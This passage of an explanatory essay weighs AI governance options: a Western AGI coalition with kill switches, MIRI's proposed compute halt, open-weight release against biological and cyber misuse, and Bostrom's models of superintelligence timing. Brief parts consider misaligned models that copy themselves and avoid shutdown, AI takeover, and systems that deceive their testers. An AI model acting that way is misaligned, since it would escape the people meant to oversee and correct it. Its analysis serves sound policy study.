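The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of all the founding members would have kill switches for the project's data centres. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stopped such training without joining would receive cheap access to the AI and a share of the equity.

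China could join later, but the proposal assumes that the US would not accept it as a founder. In the 2024 model, such a coalition is therefore closer to an American side with more partners than to the joint project. It could raise the chance of beating China and give the winner more time for safety work, but it might also provoke China to race harder.

The coalition's clearest advantage over an American national project is a lower risk of concentrating power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first AGI project could become powerful enough to be effectively a world government. If several governments share control, the others can resist when one becomes authoritarian. This protection would be weaker if the US could seize the data centres, so the proposal also includes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders.

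The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, favors stopping the most dangerous AI development altogether. Its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of four possible futures.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
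| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, the halt is best or tied for best on every risk, so it ranks first regardless of how much weight misalignment gets relative to misuse or tyranny. But the ratings are MIRI's own judgments, and they don't account for the chance of achieving each scenario. MIRI lists difficulty of implementation as a drawback of the halt.

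Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement for such a halt, led by the US and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit slightly below what several models near the frontier in 2025 used. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training.

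Such powers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which they consider a greater danger. The strength of that reply depends on the same estimates of the risk of concentrated power as the argument over a single Western project. Their draft includes limits on the new powers, such as multilateral control and transparency.

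### Whether the US and China might agree

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In September 2026, the United States and China did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

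In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. These agreements make further negotiation somewhat more plausible, but promises about communication and weapons are much easier to make than a promise to share or stop the development of superintelligence.

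American opinion is divided about whether to seek one. Anthropic wants the US to tighten controls on chips and secure a commanding lead for democracies by 2028, partly to avoid a close race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that doing so could provoke Beijing into one. If so, the 2024 model's choice between racing and ceding omits the possibility that no race has begun yet.

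Any agreement would also need verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that reliable verification could encourage countries to sign, but warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make cheating much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, inspectors would have to look for clusters about 240 times smaller. A workable agreement could therefore become less likely while governments wait for better evidence about the risk.

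## Releasing the weights of frontier models

A company can publish a model's weights on its own, whereas a treaty needs the consent of several governments and a merger of the Western projects would need the consent of at least one. After people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back. Releasing them affects all three risks, probably in different directions.

Releasing a model's weights raises the risk of misuse because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. When a developer keeps the weights private and runs the model on computers it controls, it can refuse dangerous requests, ban suspicious users and fix weaknesses. After release, the developer can't do any of this for copies running on other people's machines.

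Releasing weights may reduce concentration risk because more people hold capable AI. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights later that month so that other organisations could run and modify the model themselves. No single company decides who may use a model when several supply it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives smaller examples, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

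Releasing a model's weights could raise or lower misalignment risk. Outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. But if the model turns out to have a dangerous tendency that nobody noticed, the developer can't withdraw it.

### Two estimates of the biological risk

Two studies estimate the risk of misuse, both for biological attacks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

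Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. An expert who gave both answers should therefore have either raised the estimate to 1.5% or decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants also considered two safeguards. The first was to require closed weights for frontier models, combined with protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The second was to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, a policy that people with very different views of AI can support. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of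 non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if both safeguards were also in place.

The safeguards together therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. That reduction can't all be attributed to closed weights, because some may come from screening and some from the protection against jailbreaking. Keeping the weights closed might add very little if screening alone would stop most attacks, but if screening would stop hardly any, closed weights and jailbreak protection could account for almost all of the reduction.

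The second study, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research group GovAI, covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths if it does.

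Righetti then assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to roughly 1.0%, because in the model the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. Deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year, before any new safeguards.

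Righetti gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their medians rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000, an increase that implies about $50 billion. For the six experts alone, the medians rose from 5,000 to 7,000, which implies less than $20 billion. The reviewers read Righetti's draft before making their estimates, so the estimates are not independent of it.

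The $100 billion estimate may also be too low to base decisions on. Righetti's central figures are medians of simulated results, and a few of the simulations produce enormous death tolls. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such skewed data, the stated ranges imply a mean about four times the median. The extra harm would then be around 50,000 deaths, or $440 billion a year. Someone minimising expected losses needs the mean, as with the chain of uncertain steps in Carlsmith's argument, but here the mean depends heavily on rare epidemics, about which there is the least evidence.

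### How large the benefit must be

Let B be the yearly benefit of publishing a model's weights, and H the yearly harm from the biological abilities of AI. Let s be the share of that harm that depends on open weights, since some attackers would otherwise manage with a jailbroken or stolen model. Let n be the chance that no equally capable open model would exist anyway. If misuse is the only cost, publishing is worthwhile when

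B > H × s × n

Suppose H is $100 billion and s is 80%, near the top of the range the first study allows. If there is no substitute, the benefit must exceed $80 billion a year. If there is a 90% chance that a substitute exists, n is 10% and the benefit need only exceed $8 billion a year.

The required benefit also falls if AI helps attackers less. If AI raises the annual risk from 0.15% to only 0.3%, the harm is about $18 billion. Publishing then breaks even at a benefit of $14 billion without a substitute, or $1.4 billion if a substitute is 90% likely. The table keeps s at 80%.

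| Estimate of yearly harm | No substitute | Substitute 50% likely | Substitute 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion (risk rises only to 0.3%) | $14 billion | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $53 billion (median of all reviewers) | $42 billion | $21 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $100 billion (Righetti's central figure) | $80 billion | $40 billion | $8 billion |
| $440 billion (approximate mean) | $350 billion | $175 billion | $35 billion |
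| $1 trillion (top of Righetti's range) | $800 billion | $400 billion | $80 billion |

The break-even benefit therefore ranges from $1.4 billion to $800 billion. Users' savings give a rough idea of where the real benefit might fall. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a capability index, at 60% of the price. If customers moved $50 billion of yearly spending to an open model at that price, they would save $20 billion a year. Part of that saving would be a transfer from the closed developer's profits, but users would also gain privacy and the freedom to adapt the model.

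A benefit of $20 billion exceeds the required benefit in five of the table's fifteen cases. At Righetti's central figure, it justifies publishing the weights only if a substitute is at least 75% likely. At the approximate mean, that threshold is about 94%. So at these levels of benefit, the decision depends on both the probability of an attack and what other developers do.

### How much help current models give

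All of Righetti's harm figures assume that AI has crossed two thresholds, one for laboratory work and one for planning. If a model has only a 25% chance of having crossed both, and would otherwise add no risk, the $80 billion requirement falls to $20 billion.

Researchers disagree about how close current models are to enabling a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Kapoor and the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani co-wrote with others in December 2024, described the existing studies as early and often speculative. It argued that a confident answer required both a sound account of how an attack would happen and a reliable way to test that account.

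Since then, the evidence from computer-based tasks has become much stronger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with help from AI models. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, PhD biologists wrote better plans for a catastrophic scenario with its Claude Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

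Laboratory results are less alarming. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

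For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI and 12% without it. After learning the outcome, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

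The lab trial makes the low-harm row of the table more plausible, at least for models of that generation. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Even 11% is less than 5 percentage points above the 6.6% who succeeded without AI, which is about half the increase that Righetti's laboratory threshold requires. However, the tasks differed, and trained biologists could benefit sooner than novices.

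Experts had predicted success on the virology test too late and success in the laboratory too early. This suggests that AI acquired the knowledge early but novices still struggled with the practical work. Newer models might help with that too. The forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and at 1.3% if half of them succeeded.

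The forecasters' starting estimates also varied widely, which the averages don't show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If AI multiplied everyone's starting estimate by the same factor, the benefit needed to justify publishing would be at least 200 times larger for the second group than for the first.

A developer can narrow the uncertainty before it releases a model's weights. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The altered copy did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is a better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions, because users can train an open model to stop refusing. Even so, people may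 find better ways to use the model years later, when the developer can no longer recall it.

### When a similar model is already public

OpenAI's comparison with existing models follows an argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made in 2024. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger the models add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This corrected a common mistake in earlier work, which had shown that a model could produce dangerous information but had not checked whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere. In the break-even formula, n accounts for one part of this comparison, the chance that somebody else's open model would offer the same abilities.

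By late 2026, an open model could substitute for most closed models more than a few months old. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the same gap over time, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tracks it for hacking and related skills. Britain's AI Security Institute also studied the gap in those skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

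| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

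The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026, compared with 147.3 for o3, which had matched the virologists. The index does not measure biology, but Kimi's score suggests that an open model may already have the ability that experts associated with a 1.5% risk. For a company whose new model is no stronger than Kimi, n is therefore close to zero.

When a company at the frontier releases a model's weights, no substitute exists yet, but one will probably appear in about four months. The release therefore makes the capability public about four months early. At $80 billion of harm a year, that comes to about $27 billion. Raschka's lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would give $20 billion and $39 billion.

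However, a substitute reduces the benefit as well as the harm. Suppose a new open model would bring its users $50 billion a year if there were no others. If there is a 90% chance that people could get an equally good one elsewhere, the new model adds only about $5 billion on average. The added harm falls from $80 billion to $8 billion, so publishing is still a mistake. A likely substitute makes the decision less important, but it changes the answer only if the benefits are harder to replace than the dangers. That might be true where customers refuse to rely on a Chinese model, for example, or where competition between several open models lowers prices.

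Assuming that somebody else will publish anyway creates another problem. Suppose that five rival developers each have a 37% chance of releasing an equally capable model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.63^5, or 90%. Each company can then estimate its own contribution to the harm at 10% of $80 billion, or $8 billion, and decide that publishing is acceptable. If all of them reason this way, the world suffers the full $80 billion. A rule that bound every developer would have to be judged against the full $80 billion.

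A single government may be unable to make such a rule. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases would have left Chinese models such as Kimi available, so judged only by the misuse estimates, it would have achieved much less than an international rule. It could still have delayed the spread of abilities that only American companies had.

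The calculation so far also leaves out cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The attacks worked against six versions of Firefox and cost roughly $1,000 each. This was a demonstration by researchers, but it shows that a model half a year behind the frontier can already be useful to attackers.

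If AI-assisted cyberattacks caused another $50 billion of harm a year, and the same 80% depended on open weights, the break-even benefit without a substitute would rise from $80 billion to $120 billion. Delaying publication might reduce this harm considerably, because companies could first use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. A delay does less against a biological attack, because there is no equivalent of a software update.

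### Less concentrated power as an offset

Someone who worries about concentration of power might accept a lot of harm from misuse to keep AI in many hands. On Righetti's central figure, with no substitute and an 80% share, publishing the weights causes 9,600 expected deaths a year. How far concentration risk would have to fall to justify those deaths depends on how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent loss of checks on power.

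Davidson's 10% estimate of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years equals about 0.35% a year. The table gives the reduction in this annual risk that would offset the expected deaths, first in percentage points and then as a share of it.

| Losing all checks on power is as bad as | Reduction needed per year | Share of Davidson's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 0.96 points | More than all of it |
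| 10 million deaths | 0.096 points | 27% |
| 100 million deaths | 0.0096 points | 2.7% |
| 1 billion deaths | 0.00096 points | 0.27% |

Someone who accepts Davidson's probability of a coup, and Saeri and colleagues' comparison of lasting authoritarian rule with 100 million deaths, should favour publishing the weights if this gives a relative reduction of more than about 2.7% in the chance of a coup. The required reduction rises to 27% if the chance of a coup is a tenth of Davidson's estimate, or if we keep that estimate and use the top of Righetti's range.

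It's far from certain that open weights would bring even a 3% reduction. If a chief executive plants secret loyalties, the danger comes from the company's most advanced internal systems, while other people would have open models several months older. Those models would offer little protection if progress speeds up as sharply as Davidson thinks it might once AI automates AI research. Running a large model for many users also takes a great deal of computing power, as Moonshot discovered, so data centre owners would keep much of their influence.

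The risk of a coup would probably fall further if the leading company released the weights of its best model, since rivals and public bodies could then use the same system to examine it and defend themselves. But that release would also cause the most additional harm from misuse, because no equally capable model would be available elsewhere. A release by a company well behind the leader would add little misuse and do little to prevent a coup.

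Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that wide distribution is desirable. Krywko quotes his warning that a world dominated by open models could become "a dystopian hellscape." OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, which may influence his view, but spreading power can still create dangers of its own.

### The effect on misalignment

For anyone who thinks misalignment is a serious threat, it could be the largest part of the calculation. If an AI takeover would kill all 8 billion people, a 10% chance of one by 2100, spread evenly over the years, amounts to about 10.7 million expected deaths a year. A policy of publishing frontier weights would then matter as much through misalignment as through bioterrorism if it changed the takeover risk by a relative 0.09%. On the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%, the relative change would have to be 7.5%.

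Nobody has measured how much releasing a model's weights changes misalignment risk, and even the direction depends on the model. Current open models probably reduce the risk slightly, because researchers learn from them and the models are unlikely to take over by themselves. Releasing systems that can copy themselves, earn money and avoid being shut down could increase it. As a hypothetical example, research on such a model might cut misalignment risk by 1% in relative terms, while uncontrolled copies would raise it by 20% if the model were dangerously misaligned. The expected effects would then cancel out if the model had a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. Someone with a high P(doom) can therefore support releasing today's models and oppose releasing much stronger ones.

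A developer can also help researchers without publishing the weights, by letting vetted outsiders study them on its own computers. This preserves much of the research benefit, but the company still controls who gets access, so it does little to reduce concentration of power. Righetti lists this among the measures that reduce misuse, along with filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. If filtering removed three-quarters of the harm, the break-even benefit would fall from $80 billion to $20 billion, and most users of the published model would not notice the missing material.

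## Delaying superintelligence when waiting also costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. If an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher well known for warning about existential risk, weighs those deaths against the risk that the AI kills everyone. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

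Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves those of future generations for later work. This choice affects the answer about delay more than anyone's P(doom) does.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version allows two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

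(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to cure, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, both limits would rise, to 98.6% and 67%.

These limits apply to the chance of catastrophe from launching superintelligence today. The worried forecasters' 20% and the AI safety leaders' median of 25% cover the whole century, including any safety work that people do before the launch. Both figures are below all of the limits, so using them in the rule makes the choice seem insensitive to P(doom), but the chance of catastrophe from launching today could be much higher.

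### When to stop waiting

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), P the current risk of catastrophe and s the proportional rate at which that risk falls. A short extra wait has three effects on life expectancy, each expressed here per year of waiting:

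- The risk falls by s × P, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m1 years of life.
- People live through the wait itself, which adds one year.
- A share m0 of people die before the launch and lose a 1 − P chance of a very long life, which costs m0 × (1 − P) / m1 years.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the cost:

s × P / m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − P) / m1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for P gives the stopping point:

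P = (m0 − m1) / (s + m0)

The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the best launch date as t = (1/s) × ln[p0 × (m0 + s) / (m0 − m1)], where p0 is the initial risk. The risk at that date, p0 × e^(−s × t), simplifies to the same stopping point, (m0 − m1) / (m0 + s). If risk falls 10% a year, s is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the stopping point is about 19%.

Suppose the risk from launching now is 30%. Another year of research removes about 3 percentage points, while the deaths during that year amount to a loss of about 2.5% × 70%, or 1.75 points, so it is better to wait. If the risk is 10%, another year removes 1 point and the deaths amount to a loss of 2.25 points, so it is better to launch.

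The table shows the stopping point for several rates of safety progress, with the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
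| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A reader who recalculated the table in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that the formula gives 31.4.)

The rate of safety progress determines both whether to wait and the risk at which to launch. That risk falls from 69% to 1% as progress speeds up from 1% to 90% a year. If the risk starts at 50% and progress is very slow, launch should be immediate, because people would die while the risk hardly changed. The wait should be almost a decade if progress is moderate, but less than two years if it is very fast.

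The starting risk affects only the launch date. If it is above the stopping point, doubling it adds 6.6 years to the delay when risk falls by 10% a year, and one year when risk falls by 50% a year. With the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12%, it is best to launch immediately at every rate in the table. With the worried forecasters' estimate of 20%, it is best to wait eight months if risk falls by 10% a year. At that rate, estimates that differ by a factor of 167 lead to launch dates eight months apart, assuming each group would keep its estimate for a launch today.

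Waiting the eight months also does little for existing people, raising their life expectancy by less than one year, from 1,120 to about 1,121. The pause would do them more harm than good if it had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a permanent ban. Someone who starts at 50% gains about 210 years of life expectancy by waiting 9.4 years, and could accept up to a 24% chance of a permanent ban.

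The rule would not postpone the launch forever, provided the safety research worked. People who ran the model again a year later would not get the same advice to wait, because the risk would be lower and closer to the level at which the delay should end. One reader had suspected that the advice would be the same each time.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three considerations in turn. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts them by 3% a year. Life after the launch may be better, so he values each year after it twice as much as a year before it. Finally, most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he counts each extra year for less than the one before. The table shows the best delay after each step if risk falls by 10% a year.

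| Version of the model | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the distant centuries of life less valuable, so there is less reason to hurry towards them. But when life after the launch is much better, discounting is also a reason to reach it sooner. With a starting risk of 50% and the same quality of life before and after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

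Discounting matters far more if safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

The prospect of better lives after superintelligence does not justify launching it at every level of risk. If future benefits are discounted at 3% a year and the risk of failure falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is right only when that risk is below about 34%, even if life after a successful launch would be infinitely good. The better that life would be, the more it matters that people survive until the launch, but also that the launch succeeds.

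Bostrom admits that the figure of 1,400 years is somewhat arbitrary, but raising it would barely change the simple model's result, for the same reason. A life expectancy of a million years would raise the stopping point only from 18.6% to 19.2%, so the model would not recommend immediate launch in almost every case, as one reader thought. But if superintelligence added just 20 years of life, the stopping point would fall to 6.4%, and someone starting at 20% should wait almost 11 years instead of eight months.

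Bostrom's allowance for aversion to risk is fairly mild. He values a lifespan in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, based on studies in health economics. Under the launch-or-never rule without discounting, this lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. A power of 0.1, which is far outside the range he considers, would lower it to 30%. People in those studies were presumably thinking about ordinary lifespans, so it is hard to know how they would value living for a thousand years.

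People also have conflicting interests in when to launch, which the population average doesn't show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should wait about four months, until it is 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until it is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

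Concentration risk, such as a dictator keeping the benefits of superintelligence from everyone else, may have little effect on when to launch if waiting doesn't reduce it. Suppose that a fifth of launches that avoid catastrophe lead to a dictatorship as bad as death for everyone, and that waiting would not change this fraction. The stopping point then moves only from 18.6% to 18.5%. Such a risk is worth reducing, but it is hardly a reason to delay the launch. The stopping point would move further if life under the dictatorship were worse than death.

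### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can't study a system that does not exist yet. Bostrom therefore divides the period before launch into a first phase, when companies are still working towards AGI, and a second, when they have it but have not deployed it widely. He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the second phase, when researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work.

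In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk by nearly half. He combines this schedule of falling risk with the discounting, better lives and risk aversion described above to find the best pause.

If AGI already existed and risk fell by 5% a year in the five-year period, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5% and 1.3 years for an initial risk of either 20% or 50%. These pauses end when a period of fast progress ends, so someone with a P(doom) of 20% would want the same policy as someone with a P(doom) of 50%. At 80%, the best pause would be 6.3 years. If risk instead fell by 10% a year in that period, the best pause would still be 1.3 years at 20% but would rise to 4.1 years at 50%,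 so those two people would disagree.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the first phase. If AGI would normally take ten years, with risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime, the decision-maker should launch 8.7 years before the default date, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. This strategy, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means getting AGI immediately, if possible, and then pausing for 1.3 years.

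The recommendation depends heavily on a burst of safety progress once the system is finished. Safety work could plausibly be more productive at that stage, but the figures of 70% and 25% are assumptions, and a system capable enough to deceive its testers might be harder to study than its predecessors. Developers would also have to stop at the planned time, even though a leading company might be only months ahead of a rival.

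Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. A national security exemption could move AI work into the armed forces and raise the risk of a coup. A powerful enforcement system could make the world more totalitarian. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. He considers these dangers greater when a government imposes a moratorium than when a company uses up part of its own lead. So the same delay could have very different effects on the risk of concentrated power depending on who imposes it.

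The best length of pause also depends on the death rate during it. These examples again assume that AGI already exists and that risk falls by 5% a year in the five-year period. If dangerous uses of near-AGI systems doubled the death rate, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead reduced the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with discounting at 1.5%.

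In the simpler model, a moderate medical advance that halved the death rate before the launch would lower the stopping point from 19% to 10%, and someone starting at 20% should wait 6.6 years instead of eight months. One reader complained that Bostrom works out the consequences of such advances without estimating how likely they are. The complaint is fair, because the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only way to save most of the people alive today.

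### How much extinction risk higher incomes could justify

In Bostrom's models, longer lives justify most of the acceptable risk. Higher incomes alone would justify much less, and the amount depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. Jones studied the trade-off between higher incomes and extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best running time is very sensitive to how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes.

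A rough calculation shows why. Jones later valued the rest of a person's life at about 180 times a year's consumption. Spread over 40 years, that makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. Economists often describe the diminishing value of money with a number γ, where an extra dollar is worth 1/c^γ as much to someone who consumes c times as much as today. When γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of the next dollar, so every doubling adds the same benefit. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

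Suppose AI either causes extinction at once or makes everyone ten times richer for the rest of a normal life. With γ at 1, the value of a year rises from 4.5 to 4.5 + ln(10), or 6.8, so the gamble is worth taking at an extinction risk of up to 1 − 4.5/6.8, or 34%. The table lists the maximum acceptable risk for other cases.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Ten times richer | A hundred times richer | Ten times richer and living twice as long |
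|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 34% | 51% | 67% |
| γ = 2 | 17% | 18% | 58% |
| γ = 3 | 10% | 10% | 55% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from ten to a hundred times richer barely changes the acceptable risk, because people already get nearly all the benefit that money can provide. Doubling their lifespan raises the acceptable risk to more than half, since they have more years to enjoy the wealth. Jones similarly found that letting AI reduce mortality greatly increased the total risk his planner would tolerate.

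*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour. Two people who agree on P(doom) could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if one expects AI mainly to raise incomes and the other expects it to end ageing.

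### Whether the gamble is acceptable

Bostrom notes in a footnote that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that the launch-or-never rule then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like a plan to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. The reader thought the 97% chance of extinction was even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

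Bostrom replied that the rule shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The reader answered that the objection also applies at lower risks. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, for example, launch in the timing model comes when the risk is still 32%.

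Bostrom is right that some of the horror comes from the deliberate killing, but this does not answer the point about descendants. In the model, everyone dying is the same loss as an equal expected number of deaths in a world that recovers.

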